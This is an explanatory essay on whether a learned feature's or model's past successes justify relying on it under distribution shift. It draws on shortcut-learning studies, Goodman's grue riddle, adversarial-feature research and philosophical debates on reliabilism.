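# Track records as grounds for trusting learned features on new kinds of data

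## What does it mean for a learned feature to have a track record?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a model that names the animal in a photograph, engineers collect thousands of photographs labeled with the right names and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. During training, the model comes to compute properties of the picture that help with the answer, such as edges, patches of fur, the outline of a horned head or a stretch of green. A learned feature is a property that the model computes and uses in its predictions without an engineer having specified it. The full set of features that a model computes for a picture is its representation of that picture, usually a vector of hundreds of numbers. The encoder is the part of the model that turns pictures into vectors.

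Hospitals buy new scanners and biologists move cameras to new valleys, so models are mostly used on data that differ from their training data. People deciding whether to rely on a model in these cases often look at its track record, meaning how it did on other data unlike its training data. That leaves open whether the record belongs to a feature, a model or a whole technique, and what it is a record of.

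### Cows, grass and shortcuts

Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a model can score well on ordinary cow photographs with a feature that responds to either the animal's shape or the grass. Nothing in the photographs ensures that training produces the shape feature. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe classifiers that recognise cows in pasture but miss them on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, show the effect with a commercial image tagger. Its top label for a cow on an alpine pasture is "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. "Cow" is not among its top five labels for either of two pictures of cows by the sea, though "mammal" is for one of them.

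Ordinary testing does not catch this. Engineers normally split their photographs at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts come from the same distribution, so grass appears with cows in the test photographs too, and a grass detector passes. Test data like these are called in-distribution (ID), and data from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Data in real use are nearly always OOD to some degree. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on pictures in which stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once position no longer predicted shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (moons were smaller), and no test with the same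 layout could show which one the network had learned.

A setting is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera or a dataset. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this a domain in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing models on changes of setting; others call it an environment. Beery and colleagues used camera traps, the fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild, and treated each site as a setting. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest and tested it at those sites and at nine new ones in the same region, with the same species. Error rose from 19% at the old sites to 41% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar at old and new sites, so it probably does not explain the rise. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced error everywhere, but error still more than doubled between old sites and new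 (8% to 20%), so scenery outside the crop cannot fully explain the rise either. Lighting and camera type also differ between sites.

A core feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same across the settings of interest. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in some settings but not in others. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on which settings are of interest, and grass may work well for a farmer who photographs only his own meadow. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that researchers use "spurious" in several senses, for a feature that is irrelevant to the task, that fails to carry over to new contexts, that a human expert would not use, or that could cause harm. Only failure to carry over bears directly on a track record, since a feature that a radiologist considers irrelevant can still predict well in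 every hospital of interest.

### How the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model is used on. An invented example can illustrate its kinds. Suppose a model tells cows from camels by labeling a picture "cow" if it shows grass and "camel" if it doesn't. Half the training pictures show cows and half show camels, with grass in 95% of the cow pictures and 5% of the camel pictures. The rule is therefore right on 95% of the training pictures.

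Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. If x is the input and y is the label, p(x) changes but p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The correct label for a cow is the same at night, but a grass feature that depends on green pixels may no longer respond.

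The mix of labels can change. In a medical example from *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025), prevention lowers the share of people with an infection, but the disease looks the same in those who have it, so p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. If cows fall to a tenth of the pictures, the grass rule is still right 95% of the time overall, but its "cow" labels are now right only about 68% of the time, because most pictures show camels and a few of those camels stand on grass. The mix of groups can also change. In a task from Koh and colleagues, a model classifies land use from satellite images, and the training and test images come from the same regions. Their example model reaches 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, so its overall accuracy depends on how many images come from each.

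Finally, the relation between feature and label can change, which is called concept shift. Suppose 20% of the cows and 80% of the camels at a zoo stand on grass. A rule that labels animals on grass as cows and the others as camels would be right only 20% of the time, which is much worse than random guessing.

This change of relation is the most dangerous kind for a feature with a good record. Night pictures are visibly dark, so anyone can notice that change without labels. At the zoo, half the pictures contain grass, as in training, and the feature responds as clearly as before. Only labels from the zoo would reveal the problem, and people are less likely to collect them when the feature has a good record. More data from the old settings would not help. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points to the limiting case, a two-label task with every probability reversed,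 where anything that improves performance on the old task harms performance on the new one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined tables of census and traffic data. They attributed 80% of the drops in accuracy among 169 pairs of populations, all larger than eight points, mainly to a changed relation between inputs and label. For example, a model predicting who earns over $50,000 was 81.7% accurate in California but 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. The relation had changed because the inputs left out how well a person speaks English. When they added that census variable, the drop shrank to 2.1 points.

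Liu and colleagues expect the relation between inputs and labels to change less with photographs, since people assign the labels by looking at the picture, which holds most of the information they need. This is right about whole pictures, but a feature discards nearly all of the picture, and the discarded information can have the same effect as the missing census variable. If cows appear on a beach instead of on grass, the relation between the full image and "cow" stays the same, but the relation between grass and "cow" changes. The same shift can therefore change only the inputs for the model as a whole, yet change how one feature inside it relates to the label.

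Distribution shift does not always reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues chose datasets where accuracy dropped, but they also list several they left out because accuracy did not drop, including object recognition for driving in different places and sentiment classification of reviews by different users.

### What an entry contains

A track record can be written as a list of entries, each with a feature or model, a setting and a result. An example entry is "this classifier, nine camera sites absent from training, 41% error."

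Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a large record of this kind in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*. They ran BioCLIP 2, a species-recognition model, at 546 camera traps without training it on pictures from any of them. Accuracy was above 90% at 161 traps and between 50% and 80% at another 162. Someone who saw results only from the first group would overestimate the model's accuracy at the other traps.

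An entry's result also depends on conditions that a percentage alone doesn't show. In this study, the researchers told the model beforehand which species live at each site. They weighted all scored species equally and separately analyzed any species with fewer than ten samples in an interval. Entries also have dates, because a camera's setting can become new even if the camera doesn't move. The researchers divided each camera's pictures into intervals of at least about a month to account for changes in vegetation, weather and animal populations, and they warn that high accuracy in past intervals does not guarantee high accuracy in later ones.

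### What the record belongs to

The broadest track record a feature could draw on is that of deep learning in general, the family of methods that train large layered networks, which has had many successes. Researchers have long credited the "transferability" of deep learning when representations turn out useful for tasks they weren't trained on, but Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, finds that notion vague and doubts that transferability is a property of deep learning at all. A Stanford team tested more than 500 image models on five measures of reliability, in work funded and summarised by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Almost every change to training improved one measure without affecting the others; the main exception was starting from a pretrained model. If a model's success on one measure is such weak evidence of its success on another, the successes of other people's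 models are even weaker evidence. They may justify trying deep learning on a new problem, but little more.

A trained model is one particular set of weights. If the weights change, the earlier track record describes a different model, even if the name stays the same. Jeon and colleagues updated BioCLIP 2 with each site's own accumulated pictures, the obvious remedy for a weak site, and tested it on the next time interval. With the simplest update method, average accuracy over twenty camera traps fell from 75.8% to 53.2%, and accuracy at the trap where the original model had done best fell from 97.7% to 73.6%. A more careful method brought the average to 82.2%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same hazard for CLIP, a widely used model trained on images paired with captions, which becomes less robust after further training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

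Engineers can also freeze the encoder and train only a new final layer, a linear classifier that weighs the existing features. The representation stays the same, but its track record may not carry over to the new model. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) tested this with CLIP's image encoder and ImageNet labels. The new layer weighed the same features differently, and effective robustness fell significantly. Effective robustness is how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy lies above what its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

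The inference also fails in the other direction, because a model can have a poor record even when it has learned a good feature, if its final decision hardly uses that feature. According to *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP's representation contains both stable features and shortcuts, yet CLIP correctly identifies only about 42% of spiders on a beach when choosing between "spider" and "crab". That is worse than guessing, so the sand seems to bias the model towards "crab".

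The narrowest thing that could have a track record is a single feature, or a single direction in the space of vectors. Researchers can now identify these and switch them off. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a search through 4,096 directions in the last four layers of a CLIP model. A language model rated how strongly each direction related to background or location, and the researchers zeroed those with high ratings. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) selects features by their activity instead of by descriptions, choosing those that are more active on average when the unwanted attribute is present.

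*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) shows how far a model's record can differ from that of the feature people would credit. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, recognised 96.9% of a set of loggerhead turtles. When the researchers added noise to the region of each picture that activated one background feature, accuracy fell by 74 points. This figure is rough, because noise is itself an unfamiliar input and the percentages are consistent with a set of only 65 pictures. Still, the model's near-perfect score evidently depended heavily on something other than the turtle.

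### Three claims in one

Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Summing up the early results as "it recognises pneumonia" would have conflated three claims.

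Saying that a learned feature has a track record can involve three claims. The first is that the feature worked at the original hospitals, which was true and can be checked by rerunning it on the same scans. The second is that it will work at a new hospital that has not yet supplied labels. Rechecking old scans cannot establish this, which is an instance of what philosophers call the problem of induction. Jeon and colleagues list as an open practical question how a biologist can predict whether a model will be good enough at a new site. The third claim is that the feature tracks what people think it tracks, in this case diseased lungs.

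A forecast that a feature will keep working can be right even when the interpretation of what it tracks is wrong, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a feature that responds to grass will probably go on finding cows in the next pasture, although it does not track cows. A feature for the shape of a cow does track the right thing, but it may fail at night.

Even an observed failure is hard to interpret. CounterAnimals contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal on usual and unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models do markedly worse on the unusual backgrounds, and *SwordBench* (2026) concludes that the models rely partly on the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) objects that backgrounds alone cannot explain the gaps. *From What to How* (2025) traces over 220 failure cases to components inside CLIP, and some of these failures come not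 from backgrounds but from words with two meanings, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine.

Newer models that answer questions about pictures raise the same doubt. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked four of them, including GPT-5, 50 yes-or-no questions about objects that fitted the scene. The models scored between 96 and 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. When the researchers used the same pictures but asked about objects that clashed with the scene, or that the scene suggested but did not contain, scores fell to about 60. They attribute the drop to context alone because the pictures were identical. That goes a little too far, since the new objects may also have been smaller or harder to see. On their larger benchmark of 2,000 such questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6.

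## Why should past success with a feature say anything about new cases?

The pneumonia detector did work at its original hospitals. Expecting it to work at the next one is an induction, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that logic never guarantees such an inference, because the future can differ from the past without contradiction. He thought people make it out of habit. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman accepted much of this but raised a further problem, most fully in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Any set of observations contains many regularities, and these lead to different predictions. Goodman wanted to know what distinguishes the regularities people extend into the future from those they ignore. His "new riddle of induction" matters for learned features because training data nearly always contain more than one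 regularity that a model could learn.

### Green and grue

An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before some future date, say the start of 2040, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. A stone does not have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald dug up in 2030 is grue, and so is a blue one first seen in 2050.

Every emerald examined so far has been green. Every one has also been grue, because it was green and examined before 2040. Every observation that fits "all emeralds are green" therefore also fits "all emeralds are grue". But the first hypothesis predicts that emeralds first examined in 2050 will be green, while the second predicts that they will be blue.

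More emeralds don't help, as a little probability shows. Let E be the finding that every emerald examined so far was green. By Bayes' rule,

P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = [P(E | all green) / P(E | all grue)] × [P(all green) / P(all grue)].

Both hypotheses imply E, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds are the same as before anyone looked at an emerald. A million observed emeralds can rule out "half of all emeralds are red", but they can't favour green over grue. Anyone who thinks green is far more likely than grue must have thought so beforehand.

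Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, set the changeover in his version of the grue hypothesis at the start of 2020. Emeralds did not turn blue then, so that version is false. This does not rule out the infinitely many versions with later dates.

Goodman called a predicate "projectible" if its observed cases support conclusions about unobserved ones. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives some reason to expect that the next piece will, but finding that several men in a room are third sons gives no reason to expect that the next man is. The two generalisations have the same logical form, so we can't tell from form alone which predicates are projectible.

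An obvious complaint is that "grue" mentions a date and "green" doesn't. Goodman answered with another invented word. An object is "bleen" if someone observes it before 2040 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2040, and otherwise bleen". In their language it is "green" that mentions a date. An appeal to simplicity runs into the same trouble if simple means having a short definition, because the length of a definition depends on the words one starts with. (Aaronson, Lee and Li have a formal answer to grue that rests on sparsity, roughly the assumption that the true rule depends on few features.)

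In 1960, Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein tried to distinguish green from grue with pictures instead of definitions. They argued that a painter can represent every green thing with one pigment but needs two for grue things. Goodman replied that the painter could adopt a different convention and use one pattern of black-and-white cross-hatching for everything grue. Insisting on the usual convention means relying on habit again.

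Richard Swinburne's proposal is harder to defeat by redefining the terms. A person needs to know the date to check whether a stone is grue, but not to check whether it is green. An image classifier that receives only pixels will respond to a given picture the same way in 2050 as in 2030, so there is no need to worry that it has literally learned "grue".

Goodman's riddle also applies to the link between a feature and a label, even when the feature itself is an ordinary one. The same past successes support both "this feature goes with cows" and "this feature goes with cows in every setting tried so far, and with camels elsewhere." The rival features that cause trouble in practice are ordinary too. Grass and the shape of a cow are both visual properties that can be defined without mentioning a date, and photographs of cows in pasture can't separate them. A rule that banned every grue-like predicate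 would still leave both features as candidates.

Frank Jackson's 1975 proposal comes closer to what an engineer needs. People examined all the emeralds in the evidence before 2040, and Jackson would ask whether those emeralds would still have been grue if nobody had examined them by then. They would still have been green, and a green emerald that nobody examined in time is not grue, so "green" passes the test and "grue" fails. Dorst objects on Goodman's behalf that such judgments depend on which imagined situations count as most similar to the actual one, and that speakers of the grue language would judge similarity differently. The objection is fair as philosophy, but people can often run the test on a learned feature instead of imagining it, for example by photographing a cow on a beach.

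### Counting uses and counting successes

Goodman's answer was "entrenchment", meaning how often people have used a predicate in past inductions. His rule starts from hypotheses that have some positive instances, no known counterexamples and some cases still unexamined. When two of these conflict, he prefers the one with a predicate much better entrenched than its counterpart, provided its other predicate is at least as well entrenched as its counterpart. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" share the predicate "emerald", but people have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so he prefers the green hypothesis.

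Strictly, entrenchment belongs to the class of things a word picks out, so past uses of every word for that class count toward it. A learned feature, such as a direction in a vector of several hundred numbers, has no name or history, but it could share the entrenchment of "cow" if it responded to all cows and nothing else. But "all cows" includes cows nobody has photographed yet, so users could establish this only by already knowing whether the feature responds to those cows, which is what they wanted to find out.

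A track record measures how often a feature's predictions turned out right or wrong, whereas Goodman's entrenchment measures how often people have used a predicate to predict beyond the observed cases, whether or not the predictions came true. Failures matter in his rule only because a known counterexample removes the hypothesis. A risk score that a clinic has relied on for twenty years without checking is well entrenched but has no track record. A feature that researchers tested last month at six new hospitals has a short track record, though it is barely entrenched.

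A feature's past results are better evidence than how widely it has been used, because a bad feature can be popular but can't keep passing a test that exposes it. But past results can't favor "green" over "grue", as Goodman meant entrenchment to do. If people had been predicting with "grue" since antiquity, they would have been right exactly as often as with "green". A track record rules out the features that failed, but it can't rule out any rival that would have given the same answers.

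How strongly a success supports one explanation therefore depends on how likely that success would have been under the rival explanations. Suppose a cow classifier relies either on shape or on grass. In a pasture, it will be right 95% of the time either way. On a beach, it will be right 90% of the time if it relies on shape and 10% if it relies on grass. Each correct answer in a pasture multiplies the odds in favour of shape by 0.95/0.95, or 1, so even ten thousand of them leave the odds unchanged. Each correct answer on a beach multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so three of them multiply the odds by 729, provided the pictures are independent.

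Past success with a feature can be evidence about new cases, but only by ruling out alternative explanations for that success. The length of the record is a poor guide to how many it has ruled out.

### Is habit a good enough reason?

Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, judged the theory inadequate and offered counterexamples to the whole of it and to particular vital parts. A more common complaint is that Goodman pointed out that people usually project "green" without explaining why it deserves to be projected.

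Goodman held that people justify rules of inference by bringing them into agreement with the inferences they accept. They amend a rule when it leads to an inference they are unwilling to make, and they give up an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. On this view, an accurate description of good inductive practice is all the justification there is. Dorst distinguishes demarcation (identifying the acceptable inductions) from justification (explaining why they are acceptable), and notes that Goodman treated them as one task.

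Past use alone is hard to accept as grounds for a prediction when something depends on that prediction. Physicians applied the four humours to new cases for many centuries, which made "excess of black bile" a well-entrenched predicate but not a useful one. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model wants a reason to think the model's predictions will come true, and a history of use provides one only if the use was related to success.

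Dorst's own objection is that entrenchment fails because of the same riddle it was meant to solve. Applying Goodman's rule requires knowing which class of things people have been calling "green", but every stone, leaf and Christmas tree they have pointed to was grue as well as green. Defining "green" in other words raises the same doubt about those words. He compares this with a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. "Quus" gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 can't point to any past sum that shows they meant plus rather than quus. In the same way, the history of the word "green" can't show that people have been projecting green rather than grue.

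In its strongest form, this argument implies that nobody could learn a language from examples. Dorst acknowledges that readers may prefer to reason in the opposite direction. Children do learn what "green" means from a few examples, so human minds must find some classes much easier to learn than others. That seems to me the better conclusion, and W. V. Quine started from it.

### Quine's appeal to evolution

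In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine suggested that people are born with a shared sense of which things resemble one another. Two green emeralds look alike, but a green one and a blue one don't, even if both are grue. People group things into kinds by this resemblance and project the predicates that match those kinds. Quine used natural selection to explain why the groupings tend to be good ones. Creatures whose sense of similarity led them to expect the wrong things tended to die before reproducing, so the sense that survived is one that has led to successful inductions.

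Unlike entrenchment, this ties the preference for green to success and not merely to use. But it is also an argument from a track record, with human ancestors in place of a model and their surroundings in place of its test sets. Goodman saw that such a record can't favor green over grue, because the two have been equally useful to every creature so far and selection can't act on a difference that lies in the future. He also argued that an inborn disposition to pick out green things would need some mark that distinguishes them from grue things, and that no one had found one.

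One might reply that an animal that saw all grue things as alike would need some inner mechanism that switched in 2040, and that natural selection would not have favored one. Goodman would say that calling this a switch already assumes our way of classifying. I don't think either side has an argument the other must accept. The second limit on Quine's answer matters more in practice: our sense of similarity evolved through dealing with fruit, faces and predators, never chest X-rays or protein chains. Quine expected this limit, and thought that a mature science would gradually "slough off the muddy old notion of kind" and keep whatever classifications gave the best theories.

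Training a neural network resembles natural selection in that it keeps features that reduced error on the training data and cannot choose between features that agreed on all of that data. But training doesn't start from an inherited human sense of similarity, so a network may come to rely on regularities that no person would notice.

### Useful features that people cannot see

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that this has already happened. His evidence comes from adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them although people see nothing that should change the answer. In the best-known case, researchers imperceptibly changed a picture of a panda, and a network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In another, a few stickers on a stop sign led a recognition system to classify it as a yield sign.

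An image made to fool one network often fools others with different designs and training sets, and often into giving the same wrong label. This discovery fits poorly with many researchers' earlier assumption that networks fooled this way had memorised noise, meaning accidental quirks of their training pictures. Quirks of a single training set shouldn't carry over to networks trained on other pictures.

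Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the networks had found something real. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gives an exact definition for a task with two labels. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f assign a number to each input x. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change δ to each input:

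E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the condition on ordinary inputs and fails it on attacked ones. The definition doesn't mention humans, though Buckner glosses "non-robust" as "incomprehensible to humans". The two properties overlap in practice because researchers usually allow only changes that people can't see. Still, a faint texture could be non-robust even though everyone understands it, and a pattern could survive every small change without anyone understanding it.

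The more surprising of their two experiments used wrong labels. The researchers trained a network normally, then assigned each training picture a random target label and altered the picture slightly until the network gave it that label. They saved the altered picture under the target label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled a ship. They then trained a second network on only these altered pictures. They tested it on ordinary photographs that neither network had trained on, from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It gave the correct label about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for a normally trained network.

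They also tried a harder version in which they labelled every dog as a frog and shifted the labels of all the other classes by one in the same way. A network that learned from the visible animals would label real dogs as frogs. The second network was still right about 44% of the time, so it must have relied heavily on the invisible changes.

In the other experiment, the researchers instead removed non-robust features from the training pictures. They took a network trained to resist attacks and used the activations of its last layer to build new pictures that held mainly the features this network used. An ordinary network trained on the new pictures was less vulnerable to attack, but its accuracy on normal photographs was about 85% instead of 95%, because the removed features had carried some useful information.

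In a discussion organised by the online journal *Distill*, Eric Wallace objected that the wrong-label experiment was a special case of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so information about the correct labels could reach the second network. Ilyas and colleagues conceded this but argued that the information could only have come through the non-robust features, because nothing else in the altered pictures correlated with the new labels.

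The reply rules out that the features are noise, since noise would not have helped with new photographs. But the photographs in the final test came from the same collection as those that trained the first network, so this in-distribution success does not show that the features would help anywhere else. It also leaves open how far the features depend on the method of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), by Ang Li and colleagues, reports that non-robust features useful in ordinary training with labels became much less useful under methods that learn from unlabeled pictures, for instance by filling in hidden patches. Features that people can see carried over far better. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that belong to a particular way of training. If so, success across many networks is weaker evidence than it looks when the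 networks were all trained in much the same way.

### Between signal and noise

Buckner suggests that some of these features may be artefacts, a third possibility besides real patterns and random noise. Artefacts are systematic, repeatable patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Lens flare, for example, appears reliably in photographs taken towards the sun, but there is no bright disc in the air.

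The Doppler effect shows how an artefact can mislead one person and help another. A train's horn drops in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed. Someone who knows what causes the shift can use it to work out the train's speed, and weather forecasters use the same shift to measure approaching storms.

A mathematical example is closer to what networks do. A Fourier series builds up a signal by adding together smooth waves of different frequencies. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the sum is

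(4/π) × [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …].

The sum overshoots near each jump, reaching about 1.18 instead of 1. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, is very useful for locating the jump but misleading about the signal's height. In Buckner's example, it could help someone find the rhythm of a heartbeat in an electrical recording, but it could cause a serious error for someone using the same recording to set a pacemaker's voltage.

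An artefact's track record is therefore a guide to new cases only while the instrument, the world and the purpose stay the same. Early image generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in their output, so a detector that looked for checkerboards would have caught many fakes. Researchers then traced the pattern to the way these networks enlarged images, and changed the method. Nobody could have predicted from the detector's past successes that it would start to fail, but anyone who knew what caused the pattern could have predicted which new generators it would miss.

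A feature that people can't perceive isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, one more than most people, and can see real contrasts in plumage that people miss. Buckner thinks some of the features that networks detect may be like this, especially in problems such as protein folding, where people have made slow progress by looking for patterns they can understand. Discarding every inscrutable feature would mean losing any real ones among them.

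Gabriel Goh made a start at sorting them in the *Distill* discussion. He described "ensembles", groups of fragile features that are too weak to be useful individually but combine into a useful feature if they are not too strongly correlated. The combined feature is still non-robust. He also described "containments", which blend a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. A containment predicts well because of its robust part and fails when something disturbs the fragile part. Buckner compares it to grue, since both join a reliable property to an arbitrary one. Unlike grue, a containment has a remedy that doesn't depend on habit, which is to use the robust part alone, since it predicts at least as well and is more reliable. Finding the robust part is hard, and Buckner suggests triangulation, which means checking whether the same feature turns up under quite different training methods.

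## Can a good record alone justify relying on a model?

Some evidence in a model's favour may still be too little for a hospital to act on. Philosophers of science disagree about whether past results alone can be enough, without other support such as an understanding of how the model works. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that they can't. He accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting deep learning, but he rejects "brute inductive" justification, which appeals only to past reliability.

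### Duede's argument, premise by premise

Duede objects to citing deep learning's general record as evidence of reliability. He argues that nobody can work out the ratio of successes to failures, because nobody has access to the countless failed attempts to train a reliable model. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, also notes that researchers publish successes far more often than failures. This happens in every science, but he expects it to be worse in machine learning, where researchers often have no strong theoretical reason to expect a model to work and so learn little when it doesn't.

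Selective publication can make a success rate look much higher than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and researchers publish 90% of the successes but only 5% of the failures. The literature will then contain 180 successes and 40 failures, and a reader will put the success rate at 82% when it is really 20%.

Selective publication makes the method's general record a bad estimate of its success rate. Each published success still shows that the method can solve a problem of that kind, and anyone who knew the publication rates could correct the estimate. Duede has a better reason for setting the general record aside, which is that other people's failed attempts should count neither for nor against a particular model.

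The alternative is to cite the specific model's record. Duede grants that a model that does well on a large held-out test set has an excellent track record in one sense, but he gives three reasons why this isn't enough.

His first reason is underspecification, meaning that training can produce many models that score equally well on tests but behave very differently in use. The score is still evidence but, as with green and grue, it gives no reason to prefer one of these models over another.

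His second reason is rare cases. Many kinds of real data have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. For example, a bell curve and a Cauchy distribution, a standard fat-tailed one, can each put half of all values between −1 and 1. Values beyond ±10 then turn up less than once in ten billion draws from the bell curve, but about six times in a hundred from the Cauchy. A test set can therefore contain many odd cases and still miss most of the possible ones.

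Fat tails threaten a model's record less than Duede suggests. Grote, Genin and Sullivan's *Reliability in Machine Learning* gives the standard result that the success rate on a fresh random sample is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on further cases from the same distribution. The result holds even with fat tails, because each answer counts only as right or wrong, however extreme the input. But fat tails do undermine any claim about how much damage a rare mistake will cause, or about a new setting where different odd cases are common.

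The third reason is opacity. Engineers can read every weight in a network, but they generally can't translate the weights into reasoning about, say, lungs. Scientists usually judge a model partly by whether it represents its subject correctly. Duede argues that without this check, they can't screen out accurate models that will later fail, or find the conditions under which a given model stops working. Scorzato also holds that statistical analysis can't establish reliability without some interpretability.

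One of Scorzato's examples suggests that transparency has limits too. Newton's laws are transparent, yet physicists tested them for over two centuries before discovering that they don't always hold. Understanding a model helps people guess where it will fail, but they can still guess wrong. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that induction carries a risk of error even in science done entirely by humans, so it may be too much to demand full transparency before trusting an AI system.

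The three reasons show that a model with a good record can still fail in the next setting, not that its record is no evidence. Duede claims only that scientists can't rely on the record alone. He also rejects the idea that trust in deep learning could rest on the same grounds as trust in thermometers or human experts, because scientists stand in a different relation to the processes behind a network's outputs. He concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification.

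### Reasons from outside the model

The philosopher Juan Durán agrees that accuracy isn't enough, but thinks that people can find the missing reasons without examining the model's inner workings. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) calls his view computational reliabilism. It adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a user is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it produces true outputs most of the time. Durán treats reliability as a propensity, which includes what the algorithm would do in suitable cases that haven't come up yet, so a track record is only evidence of reliability.

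He calls such signs reliability indicators and sorts them into three types:

- Technical performance includes accuracy, tests on out-of-distribution data, and a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. It also includes validation, for example comparing a model's predictions about a disease with clinical data from earlier patients of the same type.
- Scientific practice covers the expertise of the people who build and use the model, and how well the model and its outputs fit established knowledge.
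- Social construction of reliability covers debate, replication, and acceptance or rejection by the relevant communities.

Durán's favourite example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. A team used it to look for existing drugs against Covid-19, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The search method had worked well before, and the choice fitted what biologists knew about how the virus enters cells. In an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán also takes into account the debate that followed, in which other physicians warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses.

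Durán's main negative example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, was 0.954. Durán reads this as about 95% accuracy, which is a different measure. When the researchers retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently not just memorised the photographs. Durán argues that no one is justified in believing its classifications, because "criminal" is a legal and social category and the network had no connection to anything researchers know about crime.

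The case shows that a claim can be worthless despite a high test score. But Wu and Zhang's results came from one study's photographs, so the case doesn't show that a good record from many settings would also be worthless. Durán himself doubts the accuracy would hold up on a larger and more diverse collection.

Expert knowledge can overturn a model's result even when the result is well founded. Durán describes a model by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for a patient and rated people with asthma as low risk. The rating was accurate because hospitals gave those patients more intensive care. Physicians could foresee that a hospital using the model to decide whom to send home would withdraw the care that made the predictions true.

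### Do the indicators survive a change of setting?

Most of Durán's indicators provide weaker evidence in a new setting, and he warns that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, although reporters found that many of IBM's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched local clinicians' judgment. Agreement with local clinicians is an imperfect test, since good doctors in different countries may also recommend different treatments.

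Validation against earlier patients supports predictions only about similar patients. A history of successful use has the same limit, and it can tempt people to skip new checks. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance software reused modules that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently from any flight in the modules' record, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the 16-bit integer the software tried to store it in. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

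Expertise is more useful than a track record in a new setting, because an engineer who knows what the software does can consider what will be different there. Tests under changed conditions also provide direct evidence about a new setting, if they change the conditions that matter there.

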